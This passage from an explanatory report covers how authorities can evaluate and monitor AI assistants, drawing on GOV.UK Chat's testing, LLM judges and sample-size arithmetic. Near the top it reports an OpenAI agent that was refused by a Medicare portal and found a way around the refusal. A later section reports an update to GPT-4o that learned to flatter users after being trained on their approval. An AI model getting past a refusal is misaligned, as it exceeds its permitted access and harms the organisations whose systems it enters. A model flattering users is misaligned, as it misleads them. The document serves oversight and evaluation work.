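| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

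The portal held aggregated statistics, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The harm was therefore limited, but it could have been greater if the agent had tried a different website.

Human approval was never a realistic safeguard against the OpenAI agent's Medicare breach. OpenAI found the breach in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a person who spent one second on each of a billion runs would need about 32 years. Software could have caught it sooner. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that the portal had told the agent "no" and that the agent had found a way around. Continuing after a refusal is a fairly clear warning sign, and software can detect it without judging the agent's intentions. The government's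 own systems also failed to detect the access.

OpenAI sent its email 29 days after making its internal record, a delay that better detection would not have shortened. It sent the email to an address for public tips, which staff checked once a day.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. An alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in an unintended way, and staff can then stop the training, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports. In another case, OpenAI notified the state of New South Wales of improper access within 48 hours, which Kwon credited to the monitoring, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That is much faster than 83 days, but the agent had again gained access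 before anyone stopped it.

The Australian government now plans to make companies report such incidents immediately. Infobae notes that the government's statement sets no deadline or penalty and doesn't define when a model is out of control.

An agent could enter a supervisor's databases in the same way, and a supervisor's own agent could enter a firm's systems. If an agent collecting reports from banks' portals is refused access and finds another way in, the authority has broken into a bank it supervises. The software around the agent should therefore limit it to named sites, and stop it and alert a person whenever a site refuses access. These alerts would be rare enough for someone to read them.

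## Evaluating an assistant in service

A retrieval assistant can get worse without any event that would set off an alarm, whereas an agent that works around a refusal leaves a clear trace. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring the assistant's answers. GOV.UK Chat, which answers the British public's questions from official guidance, is a useful case because its developers have published results from several rounds of testing. Its answers depend on thresholds, exceptions and dates that change, as a supervisory assistant's do. But its users know less about the rules than supervisors do, so they are less likely to notice a missing condition.

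### Three rounds of tests

The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, tested the assistant on three groups of users before releasing it.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Private web test | Web pilot for business users | Test in the GOV.UK app |
| Users | 1,000 invited | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | Not published | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | A sample | 1,084 | 1,338 |
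| Language model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the first version's answers were not accurate enough for an official website. A few contained hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The software processed whole pages, some of which were too long for the model. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Supervisors could make the same mistake with a tool that carries their own authority's logo.

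For the 2024 pilot of GOV.UK Chat, the Government Digital Service team added filters for unsuitable questions, a link for checking each answer, and an introduction that warned of errors. Experts from HMRC, the UK's tax authority, scored some answers, and the team compared others with examples written by content designers (*We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024).

That pilot also showed that users sometimes got no answer because they had worded a question in a way that the assistant couldn't answer with confidence. The team therefore let the assistant ask a clarifying question first.

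The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the other changes that led to the 2025 version. The software now splits pages along their headings and keeps the headings with each chunk, so a rule is less likely to lose its context. After the search, a ranking step favours more current and relevant types of document. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the assistant gives a partial answer. A final check can block an unsuitable answer before the user sees it. The account gives no separate result for each change, so other developers can't tell which raised accuracy most.

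The assistant became available to all users of the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity at first. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch on 14 May. It says that performance matched the recent pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental. A GDS roadmap schedules "agentic answers" for March 2027, with the assistant working in repeated cycles to find a more complete answer. That change would need a new evaluation, because most published results concern a simpler system.

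### What 90% accuracy leaves out

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy score rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). But the two scores may not be comparable, because the users, topics and language model changed between rounds, and the team does not say whether both versions answered the same questions. A fair comparison would give both versions the same questions.

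Assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that fail address only part of the question. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those answers, then out of 100 in-scope questions, about 79 would get an accurate answer, 9 an inaccurate one and 12 no answer.

An average over all topics can also hide a weak one. In a hypothetical case where 30% of questions were about tax and only 80% of those answers were accurate, the other topics would need about 94% accuracy to reach the same average. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), from a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes, found lower accuracy on a small set of tax questions. The assistant answered that no capital gains tax would arise on giving a house to a sister, although the law generally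 treats such a gift as a sale at market value. It also answered that someone with a pension of £33,000 did not have to pay back their winter fuel payment. That is true only if their total income is no more than £35,000, which the answer suggested checking only after a confident "No".

The tax expert Dan Neidle found a subtler error when he asked whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the assistant said he would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit. In fact, parents lose eligibility when their income, after certain adjustments, goes above £100,000. The assistant's conclusion might be right for someone who earns exactly £100,000 and has no other income, so a grader who checked only that could pass the answer. But the stated reason would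 still mislead that person at their next pay rise. An authority's graders should therefore check the stated rule as well as the result.

User ratings did not follow accuracy. In the 2023 test, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the 2025 test, the figures were 73% and 64%. The later survey had only 45 responses, so its margin of error is about 13 or 14 percentage points, and it could have missed a real improvement in ratings. Users also probably can't see most of the errors that experts mark. An authority can reasonably use satisfaction to measure speed and convenience, but it is a poor measure of correctness.

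The minister responsible, Ian Murray, called the assistant "much more accurate than the human context", but the published pilot results include no accuracy figure for call centre staff to support this. DSIT, the UK's technology department, reported in its official record of October 2025 that the assistant was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK but only comparable to using the site's search function.

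### Measuring the search and the answer separately

The team's software, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, tests one component at a time by comparing that component's output with an expected one, because a single accuracy score doesn't show which part of the system to repair.

Search is usually measured by precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant passages that are retrieved. If six passages are relevant to a question and the search returns ten passages, including four of those six, precision is 4/10, or 40%, and recall is 4/6, or 67%. Recall usually matters more, because a language model can ignore an irrelevant passage but can't quote one it never received. Recall is also harder to measure, because someone must first find all the relevant passages. This was the difficulty in the European Central Bank study of past inspection findings.

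Similar measures work for the facts in an answer. Factual precision is the share of the answer's statements that are correct, and factual recall is the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains. *Government launches AI chatbot*, from the British consumer group Which?, illustrates the difference with a question about tax on rent. The assistant correctly explained that landlords pay income tax on rent, that the first £1,000 is tax-free, that reporting limits apply at £2,500 and £10,000, and that new landlords must register by 5 October. It left out that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and their actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction, and that new digital reporting rules apply to some landlords.

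If those eight points make up the ideal answer, factual precision is 100% (5/5) and factual recall is about 63% (5/8). Groundedness could also be 100%, because official pages presumably support all five statements. A team that measured only groundedness and factual precision would give this answer full marks. Public Sector Network makes a similar point about the childcare answer, in which the assistant left out a threshold and did not ask for the facts needed to apply it.

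To find out why three points are missing, a developer can add the right passages to the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer becomes complete, the problem was in the search. If the points are still missing, the developer should look at the instructions or the model.

Some teams also compare embeddings to measure how closely an answer resembles the ideal one. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), which describes tests of a chatbot for policy work, used this measure partly because it is cheap. The measure is risky for answers about rules, because "Firms must report within 4 hours" and "firms must report within 24 hours" have nearly the same wording and will probably score as very similar, though one of them is wrong.

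Refusals also need two measures. Suppose users ask 80 questions that the assistant should answer and 20 that it should decline. It declines 26, 16 of them correctly. It has then declined 80% of the questions it should decline, but 10 of its 26 refusals were mistakes. It answered 70 of the 80 questions within scope, or 87.5%, which is close to GOV.UK Chat's 88%, but that rate does not include the four unsuitable questions it also answered.

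Whether a refusal is right depends on a policy that someone has to write. When Which? asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax, the assistant gave no direct answer because it is not allowed to give advice. The user may only have wanted to know what the official guidance says about gifts. An authority must similarly distinguish questions such as "What is the maximum fine for late reporting?" from "How much should we fine this firm?" before graders can mark refusals.

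### Grading with a second model

Experts can't grade every answer, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. The Government Digital Service uses judges for its automated tests, alongside expert review and live monitoring that flags possible problems for a person. DSIT says the judges measure factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness, among other things. Neither source reports how often the judges agree with the experts.

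Models used as judges have systematic weaknesses. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked models which of two answers was better and then swapped the order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases. The researchers also lengthened answers by repeating items in a list. Two weaker judges preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Some judges also seemed to favour their own answers, though the evidence was limited. The models are now several generations old, so these rates are a poor guide to current judges, but the tests are easy to repeat on newer models.

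A developer can reduce some of these biases by grading each answer alone against an ideal answer, which removes any effect of order, and by choosing a judge from a different model family. For example, the evaluation software for GOV.UK Chat can use Amazon's Nova models to judge answers written by Anthropic's Claude. However, any judge, like an automated monitor of an agent's actions, will tend to miss errors caused by gaps in the documents it shares with the assistant.

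The remaining errors distort the measured error rate, but an authority can correct for them if experts have graded a sample of the same answers. Let e be the true share of wrong answers, se the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and sp the share of good answers that it passes. The judge flags some wrong answers and some good ones, so the total share it flags, q, is

$$q = e \cdot se + (1-e)(1-sp)$$

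Solving for e gives

$$e = \frac{q + sp - 1}{se + sp - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 12% of answers, catches 80% of the wrong ones and passes 95% of the good ones. The true error rate is then

$$\frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

Of 1,000 answers, about 93 are wrong. The judge flags about 75 of them, along with about 45 good answers. These 120 or so flags give a raw error rate of 12%, which is higher than the true rate of about 9.3% even though the judge misses one wrong answer in five.

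The accuracy of the correction depends on the expert sample. Suppose the 95% comes from 200 good answers, 190 of which the judge passed. The true share could then plausibly be from 92% to 98%, and the corrected error rate from 5.6% to 12.8%, even if q and se were known exactly. Estimating se is harder, because a random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 28 wrong ones, too few to distinguish a judge that catches 80% of errors from one that catches 70%.

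Experts can use their time better by grading answers from both piles. In this example, about 62% of the flagged answers and 2.1% of the passed answers are wrong, so the overall error rate is 0.12 × 0.62 + 0.88 × 0.021, which again gives 9.3%. The authority can repeat this every quarter without assuming that the judge is as good as it was last time. It needs to grade answers from the passed pile even though few of them are wrong, because nobody would otherwise see those errors.

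That assumption often fails when a system changes. If a new version makes fewer false statements but leaves out more conditions, a judge that is good at spotting falsehoods will flag fewer answers, and the formula with the old value of se will show an improvement. The formula can also give a negative error rate. With sp at 95%, a judge should flag at least 5% of answers even if all of them are good. If it flags only 4%, the cause is either chance or an outdated estimate of sp.

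### How many answers to grade

If the error rate of an authority's assistant rises from 5% to 8%, staff see 60% more wrong answers. An evaluator who grades 100 answers before the change and 100 after it would expect to find five errors and then eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. This comparison would detect the decline only about one time in seven.

For two separate random samples, the approximate number of answers needed in each period is

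$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after the change. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 5% to 8%, n is about 1,060. At three minutes an answer, grading takes 53 hours of expert time in each period. If supervisors ask the assistant 150 questions a week, an evaluator would have to grade every answer for seven weeks in each period.

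The review for GOV.UK Chat's app test was larger, with 1,338 questions. Even two reviews of this size would reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 10% only if it reached about 13.5%. So when the team reports "the same level of performance" after launch, the public can't tell how large a decline would have to be for the team's checks to detect it.

A judge can grade far more answers, but its mistakes make a change in the true rate look smaller. With the judge in the earlier example, a rise in the true rate from 5% to 8% raises the flagged share from 8.75% to 11%. Detecting this takes about 2,760 answers in each period. The judge can grade that many quickly, but a small authority may take months to collect them.

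When the authority plans a change, such as a new model, it can learn more from fewer answers by giving both versions the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 25 of 500 questions with settled answers wrong. The new one gets 40 wrong, because it corrects 5 of the old errors but makes 20 new ones. If the versions were equally good, a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about four times in 1,000. If each version had instead answered a separate sample of 500 questions, with the same error rates, the difference would not quite be statistically significant.

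Repeating fixed questions also shows how much answers vary when nobody has deliberately changed anything. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact did this with general chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that Full Fact gave five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were generally right, but several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days and gave 2022 on others. Some also gave an allowance for asylum seekers that the government had replaced in June 2025. An authority that ran its test set only once a quarter could mistake one bad day for a decline, or miss a decline because it tested on a good day.

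### What can change after release

A fixed set of test questions can't detect every kind of decline, because it covers only what its writers thought to ask. The search index of GOV.UK Chat changes daily. DSIT says that about 100,000 pages are split into roughly 700,000 chunks, and that the index receives an automatic message whenever someone publishes or updates a page. If one of those messages failed, an outdated chunk could stay in the index, and the test would reveal the problem only if it included a question about that page.

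| What changes | Example | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | An amendment is missing from the index | Comparing the index with an official register; search recall on recently changed rules |
| Questions | Staff start asking about payment firms | Share of questions by topic; expert grades for a fresh random sample |
| Model version | The vendor replaces the model | The same test questions before and after |
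| Prompt | A new instruction asks for shorter answers | Factual recall on the test questions |
| Users | Supervisors stop opening the sources | Share of source links opened; planted errors; graded final decisions |
| Judge | A new judge model is more lenient | New grades for old answers that experts have already marked |

Shorter answers show why the choice of measure matters. A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an unsupported statement, so groundedness may rise even as the answer omits conditions.

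A change in the questions supervisors ask can lower the error rate as well as raise it. If supervisors learn that the assistant is bad at capital rules and stop asking about them, overall accuracy goes up even though the assistant is no better. The evaluator should compare results within each topic and record which topics supervisors have stopped asking about.

Some changes are easier to prevent than to measure. An authority can require its vendor to keep a named model version running until staff have tested the next one. The record for GOV.UK Chat, for example, names a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4. If the stored records that an auditor needs include the prompt, they also help an evaluator work out which of several changes caused a decline.

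### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both OpenAI, 2025) explain how the update passed its tests.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed questions, and the results looked good. It also gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it when their reactions were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. It weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called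 wrong.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user reports and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked beneficial had a bad effect together. One of them used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the model learned to give them.

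User approval was therefore part of both the training and the test. A trial that asks whether people like the answers can't reliably detect a model that has learned to please them. This is a more serious problem than the flat satisfaction scores for GOV.UK Chat, because here approval could rise while the answers got worse. An authority that lets staff rate answers should use the ratings to find cases worth examining, not as the measure of quality or the only guide for adjusting the tool.

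OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, let some users try new versions early and give feedback, and announce even small updates. The first promise is the hardest to keep, because a tester's feeling that something is off is vague and sometimes wrong, while the team that wants to release can point to good metrics. One remedy is to turn the tester's objection into a test before the release, which may take only a day.

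A test for excessive agreement is simple to build for a supervisory assistant. In the Article 40 example, the evaluator asks whether the new loan counts at 75% or in full, then asks again, adding "I assume the 75% rate applies". The facts are the same, so the answer should be too. Across 200 such pairs, the share of right answers that turn wrong measures how often the tool abandons a correct answer to agree with its user. Questions from busy supervisors will often contain mistaken assumptions, which are rare in ordinary test questions.

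### A fault in the servers

OpenAI had changed its model on purpose and misjudged the result. In August and early September 2025, some of Anthropic's users got worse answers although nobody had meant to change the models' quality. Anthropic's account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), traces this to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models.

One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version of the service, meant for much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how the system spread its load then increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other faults affected how some servers chose the next token, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

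Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different kinds of server, so the reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not chosen to report.

The early stage was hard to detect from the overall error rate, which would have risen by less than one percentage point even if every misdirected request had produced a wrong answer. By the sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 5.8% takes about 12,500 graded answers in each period. If every answer from the faulty servers was wrong, a few dozen answers from each would have been enough to identify them. An evaluator who records which server, document collection or vendor account produced each answer can look for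 a group with far more errors than the others. The overall rate also doesn't show how errors were distributed among users, and a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and began to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. An authority should do the same on its own scale and send its test questions through the tool that supervisors use, because a separate test copy may run on healthy servers and miss a fault. The authority will also face the privacy problem, since questions about named banks are confidential. It needs to decide who may read those questions before a fault occurs.

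### Gaps in monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST, collects problems of this kind from workshops with practitioners and published research. It distinguishes six things to monitor: whether the system does its task, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its effects on society. The gaps it describes include a lack of agreed methods for detecting gradual decline, logs scattered across several companies' systems, and human review that can't keep up with the pace of deployment. Because it identifies problems and open questions without testing solutions, an authority can use it as a checklist but not as evidence that a particular method works.

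Scattered logs are a practical problem even for a small tool. An authority might keep the questions, a cloud company the search results, and the model's vendor the record of which version answered. Someone has to match all three to explain one wrong answer. The authority can require this information in its contracts, which is easier before signing than after an error.

NIST also notes that there is little research on how people and AI systems influence each other over time. This gap matters for GOV.UK Chat because the tool relies on users to review each answer. Under the heading for human review in the tool's record, DSIT says that users can see the pages behind an answer and that the tool encourages them to check those pages. The published results don't show how many people open the links, or whether those who do notice errors. In the experiments on source links, most people never clicked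 them.

An authority can log whether its supervisors open the source before they use an answer, and compare the first month with the sixth. If the share of answers with an opened source falls from 60% to 20% while accuracy stays at 95%, the usual quality report will show no change, although far more of the wrong answers now go unchecked. Opening a source doesn't prove that someone read it, so the authority should also add a few answers with known errors, tell staff beforehand that it does this, and correct each one before anyone acts on it.
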